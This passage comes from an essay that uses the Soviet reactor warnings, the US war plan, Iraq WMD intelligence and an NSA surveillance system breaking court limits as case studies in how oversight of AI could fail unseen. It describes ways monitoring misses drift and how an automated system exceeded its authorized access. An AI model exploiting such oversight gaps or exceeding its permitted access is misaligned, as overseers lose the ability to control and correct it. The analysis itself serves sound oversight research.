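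Civilians didn't examine the targeting in detail until the late 1980s, when a small Pentagon team under Franklin Miller began a review that seems to have continued into the early 1990s. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb*, another review of Kaplan's book, calls it the first civilian investigation of the targets and partly blames "heavily siloed information" for what the team found. In Moscow, for example, the planners had issued separate instructions to destroy a factory, the Ministry of Defense headquarters and a railroad yard, though one weapon could have reached all three. They also needed "high confidence" of destroying each target, so they aimed several weapons at each.

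The two practices compound each other. Suppose a weapon has a 70% chance of working and the planner for each target needs at least a 90% chance of destroying it. One weapon isn't enough, so each planner assigns two, which makes six in all. But if any one of the six would destroy all three targets, the chance of destroying them is much higher than anybody asked for:

$$1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91 \quad\text{with two weapons,}\qquad 1 - 0.3^6 \approx 0.999 \quad\text{with six}$$

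Two weapons would have met the requirement for all three targets. Each planner followed the rule, and a supervisor who checked the assignments one at a time would have approved them all.

Gil Klinger, a member of Miller's team, showed the excess by drawing a fifty-mile circle around Moscow and counting the weapons aimed inside it. *The Bomb Still Ticks* (Perkovich, 2020), which also draws on Kaplan, gives the total as 689, many with yields above a megaton. The planners had already listed the weapons by target, and Klinger sorted that list by place, so he needed no new information.

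Nobody seems to have put a single number on how far the plan had departed from what presidents wanted, but the gap had lasted at least fifteen years counting from the 1974 directive, and longer counting from the first attempts in the 1960s. The gap was only partly drift, since the early plans were already enormous. Presidents changed their instructions, and much of the plan stayed as it was. The plan also had a mechanism for slow growth. According to The Strategy Bridge, Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command in charge of bombers and land-based missiles, justified its budget by the number of targets and found targets to match the number of weapons. A former commander told senators that he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets.

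Restricted access probably does more to explain why the gap lasted than why it arose. The planning staff had the whole list and could have drawn the circle themselves, but they had little reason to regard a large number as a fault. The civilians who did have a reason lacked either the list or the time and expertise to read it. Perkovich describes one president after another being briefed on the plan, reacting with horror and ordering changes, often believing that the changes had worked. Presidents could see that the plan was too big, but they couldn't easily check whether anyone had carried out their orders.

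Secrecy was one obstacle among several, and Perkovich gives at least as much weight to the armed services, the weapons laboratories and their allies in Congress. Miller's review did have an effect. An Arms Control Association review of Kaplan's book credits Miller and his colleagues with deep cuts in strategic weapons. General Lee Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1991, also went through the plan target by target. Changing the plan took people with full access, a written standard to compare it with, and the authority to act. Most of the evidence on Miller comes from reviews of a single book, so they agree partly because they share a source.

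### Warnings about the Soviet reactors

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a safety group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), corrected the group's first report, which had relied on Soviet testimony and mostly blamed the operators. It also reprints a Soviet commission's 1991 report on the accident. The two documents show that specialists had known about the reactor's most important weaknesses for years before the accident.

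The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. Because the graphite does most of the slowing, the water mainly absorbs neutrons, the opposite of its role at Oak Ridge. If the water turns to steam, more neutrons survive and the power can rise, which makes more steam. Engineers measure this effect in units of β, the small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the reaction has a surplus of more than 1β, it grows too fast for anyone to control.

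The steam effect changed slowly as the reactors aged. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, it went from −0.22β to +5.1β as the fuel burned up and staff removed extra neutron absorbers. Two reactors at Chernobyl changed in almost the same way. In 1976 the designers decided on richer fuel to make the reactors more stable, but the value crept back toward +5β as that fuel burned up. Engineers had measured this drift, but the designers still relied on a calculation in which a loss of cooling water would add 2β at first and then shut the reaction down. According to the Soviet commission, the designers, the plant operators and the regulator all failed to give the measurements proper weight.

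The control rods had another flaw. A length of graphite hung below each rod's absorbing section, with water beneath it. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite displaced that water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before it slowed down. An emergency shutdown that dropped enough rods at once from the top could briefly increase the power.

An accident at Leningrad on November 30, 1975, which released radioactivity, should have alerted people to flaws in the reactor's design. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The Soviet commission believed that the experts who looked into reactor safety afterwards understood that the design was responsible. Those experts recommended new calculations to check whether the emergency shutdown system was adequate, but the commission found in 1991 that nobody had carried out their recommendations. Nobody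 told the people running the other plants the real causes either.

The IAEA blames poor communication between the organizations that ran the plants and doesn't specifically blame secrecy rules. The industry's structure can't have helped. A 1966 decree made one ministry responsible for the reactor's science and design and another for operating the plants, and until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the design ministry. Dividing the work this way could keep information inside each organization even if the accident report wasn't classified.

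After the 1975 accident, operators did get a rule that they had to shut the reactor down if the neutron-absorbing effect of the rods still in the core fell below that of 15 full rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, a deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and at other plants thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly distributed across the core. He had an interest in saying so, since the official account blamed the operators, but the IAEA also concludes that operators didn't know what the limit meant for safety. Research after the accident found that with the equivalent of only seven rods left in the core, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. Operators also had no convenient way to check the rod equivalent, because a computer about 50 meters from their desk calculated it and took 10 to 15 minutes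 each time.

This supports Feynman's side of the dispute with the colonel. The Chernobyl staff knew the rule but not the physics behind it, and they treated it as good operating practice that they could bend for a few hours.

The failure to act on the later warning is harder to blame on secrecy. In late 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, discovered that the rods could increase the reaction. Others measured the same effect during the startup of Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that later blew up. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would restrict how many rods operators could raise all the way. He never imposed the restriction, and the matter seems to have been forgotten. Many people apparently believed the effect would matter only in conditions that could never occur.

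The 1983 findings reached the plants, unlike those from 1975, but neither set prevented the accident. After 1975, what failed was permission to combine, or at least the practice of combining, since the plant operators never got to compare the Leningrad findings with their own data. In 1983 the warning arrived, but its readers didn't recognize how serious it was and the designers didn't follow it up. The comparison is imperfect, because people who didn't know what had really happened at Leningrad may have found the Ignalina warning easier to dismiss. Still, it suggests that sharing a finding achieves little if no one has the job of acting on it.

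Outsiders helped work out what had happened. Some foreign analysts found that the steam effect alone didn't reproduce the power surge that Soviet scientists had reported. They proposed that the rods had contributed, which Soviet experts hadn't mentioned at the 1986 meeting. The Soviet side acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. Its 1991 commission then gave a full explanation by comparing the design with the safety regulations in force when the plant was designed. It found violations of nine articles in one set of regulations alone.

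### Does the comparison hold for AI?

In each of these cases, whoever recognized the problem had something fixed to compare it with. Segrè could recognize the problem from a glance at a bottle because neutrons behave the same way in Tennessee as in New Mexico. Miller's team had the presidents' guidance, and the Soviet commission had the regulations. The foreign analysts could infer an undisclosed flaw because they could use the laws of physics to calculate how large the surge should have been.

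Drift in an AI program may have no such standard. If an expert visitor learned that people's share of a department's decisions had fallen from 74% to 26%, as in the earlier example, she could report the change, but she would have no equivalent of a critical mass to mark the level at which the department loses control. The test of people's ability to work without the AI comes closer, since a team that can't do its job in the exercise has clearly lost some of that ability. But someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

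A department could set its own limits in advance, such as a minimum share of certain decisions to be made by humans, so that a reviewer has something to compare the records with. This might be the most useful practice to copy from these cases. But the 15-rod rule shows how such limits can fail. Staff who don't know what a limit is for will probably treat it as paperwork, and if its purpose is secret, they may have no way to find out.

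The war plan seems the closest precedent for gradual loss of control. It grew out of many decisions that were each defensible, and the people closest to it disagreed with outsiders about whether there was a problem. An officer who believed that every target needed several weapons could see 689 of them aimed at targets around Moscow as thorough planning. Managers who have saved time with each handover to AI may view a falling human share of the work similarly.

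The RBMK reactors shared a design, so a flaw found at one plant was a warning for all of them. Similarly, a fault in one copy of an AI model may be a warning about its other copies.

We also know about these three cases because somebody eventually noticed. Problems that an expert can recognize are more likely to be recorded than problems that no one can, so these cases probably make hidden dangers look easier to spot than they are. Only the war plan's problems came to light through a review of the plan itself. At Oak Ridge, the discovery began with a visit about bad measurements, and no one compared the whole RBMK record with the rules until after a reactor had been destroyed.

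## What did stovepiped intelligence miss before the Iraq war?

In March 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, arguing that Saddam Hussein's government was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s. It found no good evidence that Iraq had started making such weapons again. *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), by the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction (the WMD Commission), concluded that American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments. The commission and several British inquiries worked out in detail who had known what, and when. Some insiders never received information that would probably have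 changed their minds. Others had it and explained it away, so the episode gives some idea of how much the barriers to sharing information mattered.

### The report that the experts couldn't read

In September 2002, the British government was drafting a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. The specialists best able to check it worked in the Defence Intelligence Staff, part of the Ministry of Defence, where Brian Jones ran the nuclear, biological and chemical branch. Some of them objected that the draft described Iraq's current weapons production with more confidence than the intelligence they had seen could support. Much of what we know about the dispute comes from the Butler Review, an official inquiry that reported in 2004, and from the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, which quotes the review at length.

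On September 11, 2002, MI6 issued a report from a new source who claimed that Iraq was speeding up production of chemical and biological agents. Very few senior people received it. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, later explained that the service wanted as few people as possible to know the source existed during a sensitive early period. On September 12, Dearlove told the prime minister, Tony Blair, about the source, who he said "remained unproven", according to The Independent.

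*What they didn't tell us about WMD* (Jones, 2006) describes how this report ended the argument. At the last drafting meeting, on September 17, Defence Intelligence insisted that the dossier make its uncertainty clear. Officials replied that the new report proved the case, but that the analysts couldn't see it. The analysts' own bosses then barred them from objecting further, and the government published the dossier a week later.

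In July 2003, MI6 withdrew the report and another it had issued on September 23 because it no longer trusted the chain of people behind them. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the person who had supposedly supplied the information denied doing so.

The Butler Review accepted that MI6 had good reason to protect a new source, but saw no "insuperable obstacle" to letting the experts read the source's report. It concluded that withholding the report had made the dossier's claims about chemical weapons production stronger than the intelligence justified. The secrecy had also deprived MI6 of advice from the people best able to judge the source.

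In terms of the three conditions for visibility, someone had recorded the information, but the people allowed to combine it with everything else were not the ones who could recognize its weaknesses. The secret report also overrode a doubt the analysts had already raised, which a mere gap in their knowledge couldn't have done, and they couldn't argue with evidence they weren't allowed to see. Something similar could happen to the satellite analyst from the earlier example. If she complained that her team had stopped checking the AI model's labels, a superior might tell her that another program had tested the model thoroughly, but that she wasn't cleared to read the results. That might well be true, but she would have no way to find out, and most people in her position would probably drop the matter.

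Jones believes that officials used the report deliberately to get the dossier past the experts. The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion and concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body that approved the dossier, had no reason to know that the experts hadn't seen the report. Jones replies that several people on or around the committee did know, including its chairman. Jones was close to the events but also had a grievance, and his charge of deception goes well beyond what the inquiries found. Jones and the review agree that the experts should have seen the report. Jones adds that when intelligence experts finally read it, they rejected it within hours. He heard this secondhand, but if it is right, a few more readers in September 2002 would have made a real difference.

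Parliament's oversight committee read the intelligence and reported in September 2003 that it understood why the intelligence chiefs had taken their view. Its report didn't mention that MI6 had withdrawn the intelligence two months earlier, although Dearlove had reportedly told the committee.

Ministers accepted the criticism in *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), the UK Government's formal response to the Butler Review, and announced a procedure for circulating sensitive reports more widely "when necessary". This seems a sensible fix, but someone with access to a report still has to realize that an expert without access could help.

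### How one man's story became a national judgment

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that Iraq could have them. The WMD Commission traces the change largely to an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile facilities. Charles Robb, who co-chaired the commission, says in PBS's *Inaccurate Intelligence* that the case for one category of weapons rested "98-99 percent" on a single witness who turned out to be a fabricator.

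A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball, refused to let the Americans question him, and passed its notes to the Pentagon's human intelligence service. The Pentagon service sent out almost 100 reports based on those notes between January 2000 and September 2001. It regarded itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts could confirm that his story was technically plausible, but they were badly placed to check whether he had really seen what he described.

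Several people did have doubts about him, as the commission describes:

| When | Who had the doubt | What they knew | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA | Curveball had a hangover at their meeting and spoke excellent English, though the foreign service had said he spoke none | He told CIA officials informally, and the analysts kept trusting the source |
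| 2001 | Two foreign services | Satellite images showed a wall across the route that the mobile units supposedly took | CIA analysts set the images aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary trick |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service | Some of his behavior was typical of fabricators | CIA analysts heard this and still found his technical detail convincing |
| Autumn 2002 | The head of a CIA operations division | A representative of the service handling Curveball said over lunch that he might be a fabricator | The division head passed this to three offices but thought it "no big deal" |
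| December 2002 | One of that division's managers | Nobody had vetted Curveball properly, and he had become less helpful after getting residency | She lost the argument to a weapons analyst, and the written summary played down her concerns |
| Early 2003 | The division head again | He says he warned the CIA's director and deputy director | Neither man recalls a warning |

On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims about mobile laboratories to the United Nations. The commission found no evidence that anyone had told him about these doubts. He and his staff had spent days trying to remove every dubious item from the speech, so he might well have cut the passage if he had known.

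The division head thought the lunch conversation was unimportant because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He said he couldn't imagine that Curveball was "it". He knew the source was shaky but didn't know how much depended on him. The weapons analysts who did know didn't share his doubts. The two sides did eventually meet and argue, but the commission found that the criticism became "less pointed" when people put it in writing and as it rose through the CIA. A director who relied on written summaries would have seen a much milder version of what the division's staff were saying.

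Another failure before the speech was closer to a pure problem of separated information. In May 2002, the Pentagon's human intelligence service warned that a source connected to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, was a fabricator. But it didn't recall his report on mobile laboratories, and analysts soon began using the report again. One of the service's officials attended both of the final meetings where Powell's team checked the speech. He knew about the warning and was present while the team discussed the source's claims, but he didn't know they came from the same man. The service could have prevented this without declassifying anything, either by attaching its warning to the original report or by having its official look up the sources beforehand.

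### When one source looks like several

Intelligence agencies use compartments and hide their sources' identities to protect those sources. But when identities are hidden, readers may count the same evidence more than once. The WMD Commission found that analysts often couldn't tell whether several CIA reports came from one person or from different people.

A simple example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that Iraq does or doesn't have mobile laboratories, and that a source is three times as likely to report them if they exist. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Four independent reports multiply the odds by three each time:

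$$3^4 = 81$$

That gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of almost 99%. But if all four reports come from one man repeating himself, the odds should stay at 3 to 1. An analyst who can't see the sources' names doesn't know which calculation to use.

The commission also warns that intelligence services in different countries can produce "false corroboration" by sharing reports without saying where they came from. In its view, extensive intelligence sharing helps explain why Western services seemed so unanimous about Iraq.

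Hidden identities explain only part of the mistake about Curveball. The CIA's weapons analysts knew that he had supplied about 100 detailed reports on mobile facilities and that the other sources had supplied one each. But the estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", so its readers couldn't easily tell how heavily it depended on him. Some of the people who helped prepare the estimate didn't know this either.

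Curveball's reports on biological weapons also affected the judgment about chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had begun to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical program. The reports moved them away from that view, because a country hiding a biological program was probably hiding a chemical one too. A policymaker who read that Iraq had both kinds of weapons might have thought each conclusion supported the other, without realizing that confidence in both came partly from Curveball.

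Compartments can also make a bad source look better than he is. In July 2002, a source reported that Iraq had been making chemical weapons as of 1998. He also reported on its missile, nuclear and biological programs. Hardly anyone should have had access to all of that, because the Iraqi government compartmentalized its sensitive weapons work. But the American agencies had compartments too, and working-level analysts saw only the reports in their own fields, so to each of them he seemed to have good access to one subject. Even a list of the topics he had covered would have given them good reason to be suspicious.

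This is the clearest American example of a problem that was easy to see once the parts were put together, but that people could miss in any one of them. Finding it required only a list, not the hundreds of counts that the pooled tests described earlier need to distinguish a real change from chance.

Satellite images misled the chemical weapons analysts in a different way. From March 2002, they believed they were seeing more shipments at suspected sites, including a kind of tanker truck that Iraq had once used for chemical weapons, and they concluded that Iraq had resumed production. But the United States had expanded its satellite coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites that month, and not all the analysts knew. If a truck visits a depot one day in ten, photographs on 10 days will catch it about once and photographs on 30 days about three times. One of the most important sites, the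 Al Musayyib barracks, had no regular coverage before March 2002, so the analysts had no baseline for it. A reviewer with every compartment's AI records could make the same error, mistaking a change in what a compartment logs for a change in its AI, unless she also knew how the programs had collected the records.

### Were the barriers or the assumptions to blame?

Although the WMD Commission criticizes poor information sharing, it attributes the biological weapons failure "first and foremost" to strong assumptions about Iraq. Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons before, had used chemical ones, and had fooled inspectors, so it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq was doing so again. But the analysts came to demand proof that the weapons didn't exist and treated the absence of evidence as a sign that Iraq had successfully hidden them. One CIA memorandum argued that years of fruitless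 searches by United Nations inspectors indicated that the mobile units were "well hidden".

The commission contrasts this with the failure before the September 11 attacks, when different agencies held pieces of information that nobody had put together. On Iraq, it says, analysts mostly knew what their colleagues thought, and the problem was that most of them agreed.

The best evidence for this view is that the people with the most access to the doubts about Curveball were among his strongest defenders. The CIA's biological weapons analysts received messages about his erratic behavior, heard from a foreign service that distrusted him, and had the images of the wall. Removing barriers wouldn't have helped much. New evidence didn't help quickly after the invasion either. Analysts who went to Iraq learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began, and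 that he had been abroad during a fatal accident he said he had witnessed. By the end of October 2003, they had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false", but the CIA didn't recall it until May 2004. Its managers had a partial excuse, since the search was still going on and they hadn't yet questioned him themselves.

In *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, published by the Arms Control Association, Ellen Laipson, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, also emphasizes analysts' assumptions. She says analysts were on "automatic pilot" about Saddam's behavior long before 2002. United Nations inspectors began to doubt in the mid- to late 1990s that large stocks remained, but American analysts tended to think a UN body was less tough-minded than they were. Laipson criticizes rules that let an agency control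 who else receives the intelligence it produces. She also thinks the commission understated the political pressure on analysts, partly because its mandate excluded how policymakers used the intelligence.

However, barriers can help a weak assumption last, because fewer people see how little evidence supports it. For years, the foreign service refused to let the CIA interview Curveball, which protected the source that the analysts' assumption depended on. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall, and the agency concluded that he had made up his reports. Even so, the commission doubted that the agencies would have reached a different overall conclusion if they had considered more seriously whether Saddam had given up his weapons, though they would probably have been less certain.

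The dossier is the strongest case against the barriers, since a few more readers in London would likely have weakened its claims about production. Compartments also helped the source who reported on too many subjects escape suspicion. In the dispute over Curveball, barriers mostly affected what Powell and other readers knew, while the analysts' confidence came mainly from their assumptions. The mistake about the trucks required both barriers and assumptions, because an analyst who didn't already expect to find chemical weapons might have thought of water or fire trucks first.

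The assumption that the AI is working well is the one most likely to hide drift. A reviewer who believed it could have access to everything and still find nothing wrong, because she could take a drop in overrides as proof that the model had improved and a rise as proof that oversight was working. Planting known errors in the AI's work helps partly because it makes people decide in advance what result would change their minds.

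### Iraqi insiders who thought the weapons were elsewhere

The comparison with AI is limited because Western agencies were judging a foreign state that tried to deceive them and that they mostly couldn't enter. A department looking for drift in its own systems can require programs to keep records, interview the staff and switch off the AI for an exercise. The agencies also saw a danger that didn't exist, while the worry about drift is that people will miss a real one.

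The Iraqis are a closer match because they were judging their own organization. Before the war, American analysts feared that Iraq would use chemical weapons if invading troops crossed a "red line" around Baghdad. A senior Iraqi officer later explained that the line was simply where Iraqi units would stop retreating. Yet according to the WMD Commission, which draws on the Iraq Survey Group's findings, generals and high-level defense officials believed that a plan to use chemical weapons existed, though they knew nothing about it themselves. But when the Iraq Survey Group interviewed 30 of about 60 key chemical weapons scientists, all 30 denied having done any chemical weapons work since 1990.

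The evidence about the generals is thin, because the commission gives it a single sentence and officials questioned by the victors had reasons to claim ignorance. But the belief is easy to understand. Saddam had ordered the stockpiles destroyed in 1991 to avoid detection and get international sanctions lifted, but he left others unsure whether he still had weapons so that he would look strong. In a state that compartmentalized its weapons programs, a general who had no chemical shells could easily suppose that another unit had them.

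To see how little he could learn from his own unit, suppose there are 20 units and each commander is initially 90% sure that exactly one of them has chemical weapons. Otherwise, none does. A commander then checks his own stores and finds nothing. If the weapons exist, there is still a 95% chance that his unit isn't the one holding them, so his confidence should fall only to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.895$$

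After finding no weapons in his own stores, the commander is 89.5% sure that Iraq has them, down from 90%. All 20 commanders could make the same check and remain almost as confident as before, although their 20 answers together would prove that there were no weapons. Checking his own stores again wouldn't help him. He would have to ask the others, which was presumably dangerous under Saddam.

Program managers could make the same mistake about human control of AI. Suppose each of 20 managers knows her own team now approves almost everything the AI proposes. She may not worry much, because she assumes the supplier tests the model carefully or some other program checks its work more thoroughly than hers does. In the earlier example of 25 compartments, each manager had a faint signal that she could easily mistake for chance. Here, each manager knows what her own team does but is wrong about the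 other teams. Better measurements inside her program wouldn't correct that belief, but asking the other managers how often their teams approve the AI's proposals would.

Saddam, at least, knew that Iraq's weapons were gone, because he had ordered their destruction. If people gradually lose control of AI, no one has to order it, and perhaps no one at the top will know that the careful checking everybody relies on has stopped.

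## Has an automated system broken its limits unseen inside a secret program?

This has happened at least once. From May 2006 to January 2009, an automated system at the US National Security Agency (NSA) checked incoming phone records against thousands of numbers that a court had not allowed it to use. The system was a simple matching program, not AI. Some insiders knew how it worked, but the judges who had set its limits and most of the people responsible for enforcing them did not. The government released many of the documents in September 2013, with passages blacked out, so outsiders can now trace much of who knew what.

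### The court's rule and the alert list

On May 24, 2006, a court that rules on surveillance requests in secret first ordered phone companies to give the NSA their call records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said or the subscribers' names. Analysts used the records for "contact chaining". They started from one number, called the seed, and found every number that had been in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, for up to three steps. If each number had been in contact with 40 others, three steps could lead from one seed to more than 65,000 numbers.

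One seed can expose many people, so the choice of seed matters. Under the order, the agency could access "the archived data" only with a number for which specific facts raised a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups. If an American used the number, that suspicion couldn't rest solely on speech or other activities that the First Amendment protects. Seven NSA officials could approve numbers, and the agency's lawyers also had to review those used by Americans.

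The NSA had developed its alert list before the order, to help analysts decide which records to look at first. As new records arrived, a program compared them with the list and sent an alert if, for example, a listed foreign number had been in contact with an American one. If the listed number was already approved, the system could start contact chaining automatically. If it wasn't, the system only notified the staff, who then considered whether there was enough suspicion to approve it. The court had required the agency to establish suspicion before searching, but the agency was searching the new records for unapproved numbers first.

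The list held 17,835 numbers on January 15, 2009, and only 1,935 of them were approved, according to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). The other 15,900 included numbers that nobody had assessed and some that staff had assessed and rejected. In a sworn declaration filed with the memorandum, Lieutenant General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told the court that none of the 275 intelligence reports the agency had produced by chaining through these records started from an unapproved number. This limits the known harm, although the finding comes from the agency itself.

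### How the error lasted

The problem arose from the word "archived", which the court used to cover all the data, including records that had only just arrived. At the NSA, the word normally meant data in the storage systems that analysts search. The alert program checked records before they reached those systems, so its designers believed that the suspicion rule didn't apply yet. DeLong and Hennessey (2016), in *Understanding Footnote 14*, defend this as a natural reading, because the word "archived" would add nothing if the court had meant all the data.

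The day after the order, operations staff sent their draft procedures to the agency's lawyers, who approved them that same day. A close reading of the draft would have shown that the list contained both kinds of numbers. One lawyer added a reminder about the suspicion rule, but the reminder covered only searches of stored data.

The court could have corrected the misreading if it had received an accurate description of the alert list. In August 2006, an NSA lawyer drafted the agency's first report to the court and wrote that a foreign number went on the list only if it met the suspicion standard. He asked colleagues to make sure everything in the draft was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the error. In a later review of the whole system, the NSA (2009) found that his description matched a similar process in another program.

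DeLong and Hennessey explain how so many readers missed the mistake. The lawyers relied on operations staff to catch factual errors, and operations staff relied on the lawyers to know what mattered legally. The Justice Department relied on the NSA, and the court relied on the Justice Department. The text became a template, and every report through December 2008 repeated the mistake. The reports also got the size of the list wrong. The last one put it at 27,090 numbers, which was the count of approved numbers in a separate table of past decisions.

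The inspector general, the general counsel and the compliance office all monitored the program. Staff also met monthly about it and other sensitive activities until January 2008, when managers decided that monthly in-person meetings were no longer necessary. But the overseers concentrated on whether analysts followed the rule when they searched stored records. For almost three years, Justice Department lawyers spot-checked the agency's decisions to approve numbers and, according to the NSA, never found a faulty one. However, they sampled only those decisions, so they couldn't find numbers that nobody had assessed. If they had picked two numbers at random from the alert list itself in January 2009, they would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one without approval.

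This violation began almost as soon as the court issued its first order, rather than building up slowly like drift. The court had put the limit in writing, and overseers didn't need earlier measurements or a pooled test to find the violation, yet it lasted about 32 months.

The inspector general's office came closest to catching it. In April 2006, before the order existed, the office suggested that any future order spell out the alert process, but the agency didn't adopt the suggestion. Later that year the office examined the program's controls and called them adequate. By then operations staff had indicated to the office, in internal correspondence, that the numbers on the list were approved. The office also recommended regularly checking the numbers analysts searched against the approved ones. Managers agreed, but said they would first need two more programmers.

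The court later demanded to know who had been aware of the unapproved numbers. In his declaration accompanying the Department of Justice's memorandum, Alexander listed about ten people who knew, or may have known, from May 2006. Five of them, including two lawyers, were also on the distribution list for the reports to the court, though he cautioned that they hadn't necessarily read them. Still, these five had access to both the facts and the false description and could have compared them without anyone's permission. The technical staff he listed, who probably understood the system best, didn't receive the reports.

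### One meeting, then a review of the whole system

On January 9, 2009, Justice Department lawyers visited the NSA for a briefing on the phone records. They had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions, where the unapproved numbers had apparently never come up. This time they asked how the alert list worked, and someone from operations told them. The lawyers emailed the agency that day to check that they had understood. They received written confirmation on January 14 and notified the court the next day.

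In their first attempt at a repair, the agency's engineers tried to limit the alert list to approved numbers but loaded the wrong list, a table of about 27,000 numbers marked as approved. About 600 of these were American numbers that had never had the required legal review, and 46 of them set off alerts. The NSA shut the alert system down on January 24.

Four days later the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) wrote that the searches appeared "directly contrary" to its order and to officials' sworn statements. It demanded an explanation, and Alexander ordered what the agency called an end-to-end review, covering everything that happened to the records from their arrival to their use in intelligence reports.

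The reviewers soon discovered a second automated system that had been breaking the rule since May 2006. Counterterrorism analysts used a tool that showed whether a phone number appeared in the agency's data, how many contacts it had and when it was first and last active. Other software often ran the tool automatically. The tool searched the court-ordered records along with data the NSA had collected under other rules, and it merged the results into one summary without showing the source of each. Analysts with no authority to search the court-ordered records were doing so without knowing it. The agency confirmed the problem on February 19 and cut off the tool's access the next day. The same thing could easily happen to users of an AI assistant that searches several databases at once.

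In March, the court stopped letting the NSA approve numbers itself and required it to get the court's permission for each one, except in emergencies. The judge concluded that the agency had violated the suspicion rule so often that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively".

The review took until June 2009. The NSA put technical, legal and operational experts on one team because each group had previously understood only part of the program. They diagrammed the full data flow and divided its 8 main components into 248 sub-components. They then checked the components against 93 requirements drawn from the court's March order and the government's statements to the court. If every requirement had applied to every sub-component, this would have meant about 23,000 checks. A similar exercise might help with AI systems that operate across several programs.

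The team found nine new areas of concern. One was a database with details of individual calls. The compliance office had never audited this database because it didn't learn that it existed until January 2009, from the analysts. The database had logged the analysts' searches, but the logs didn't always show the detail an auditor most needed, which was the approved number that was supposed to justify the search. When the compliance office later audited samples of the old searches, it found none that were improper.

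In other cases, information had spread further than the court knew. Only 20 analysts had permission to search the records, but they routinely shared results with more than a thousand colleagues. About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could open unedited results through a shared database. The agency had disabled the link in the summer of 2008, but people who had kept the web address could still get in. Software developers had run 20 searches while testing a new tool, without knowing that it accessed the court-ordered records.

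Some of the remaining problems involved approvals. If one of a person's numbers or accounts was approved, analysts treated the rest as approved too, a practice the agency hadn't fully explained to the court. A few American numbers also missed legal review because analysts had picked the wrong option on a screen. Most of these problems were minor compared with the alert list, but nobody had found them by checking individual analysts.

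### Confusion or convenient ignorance?

The NSA concluded that its problems had no single cause. It mainly blamed a "basic lack of shared understanding" among operations staff, engineers, lawyers and overseers, along with the system's complexity and oversight that focused on analysts. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) largely agrees, but adds that the agency had sometimes handled these records like its other data, without enough regard for the court's special rules.

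The best-known explanation comes from Alexander, who wrote in his declaration that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture, and that this "probably also contributed" to the false description.

Critics find this too convenient. emptywheel's *Keith Alexander's Ignorance By Design*, a blog post written when the documents came out, objects that he never explains how he knows this, and that he says it while discussing legal compliance rather than system architecture. The second objection is strong, because people could know that the alert list contained unapproved numbers without understanding the whole architecture, and several did. Harsher critics, whom DeLong and Hennessey quote, accuse the agency's lawyers of routinely lying and the agency of willfully applying looser rules to the records.

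DeLong and Hennessey reply that nobody lied and that good-faith mistakes compounded one another. Both used to work at the NSA, and DeLong became its director of compliance in 2009, so they know the system well but have some interest in this conclusion. They also broaden Alexander's claim. They say his sworn declaration traces the failure to nobody having a complete legal, operational and technical understanding. The declaration covers only the technical part, though the broader claim may well be true.

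The documents are more consistent with a mistake than with a plan to deceive. Staff submitted their procedures for legal review, the lawyer asked colleagues to check his draft, and the agency confirmed the problem within five days of the Justice Department's question. But most of the evidence about intent comes from the agency's own investigation. The mistake also let the agency check new records against about nine times as many numbers as it otherwise could have. People have little reason to question a reading of the rules that makes their work easier, so a mistake like this can last a long time without anyone choosing to hide it.

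### How much did need-to-know contribute?

The agency granted access to particular sets of data on a need-to-know basis, and some of the program's paperwork was in a compartment. Alexander mentions in a footnote that the NSA had "de-compartmented" several exhibits, including the inspector general's 2006 report, so that the court could consider them. But this doesn't show that need-to-know rules kept anyone from finding the error, and neither the agency's review nor DeLong and Hennessey list them as a cause.

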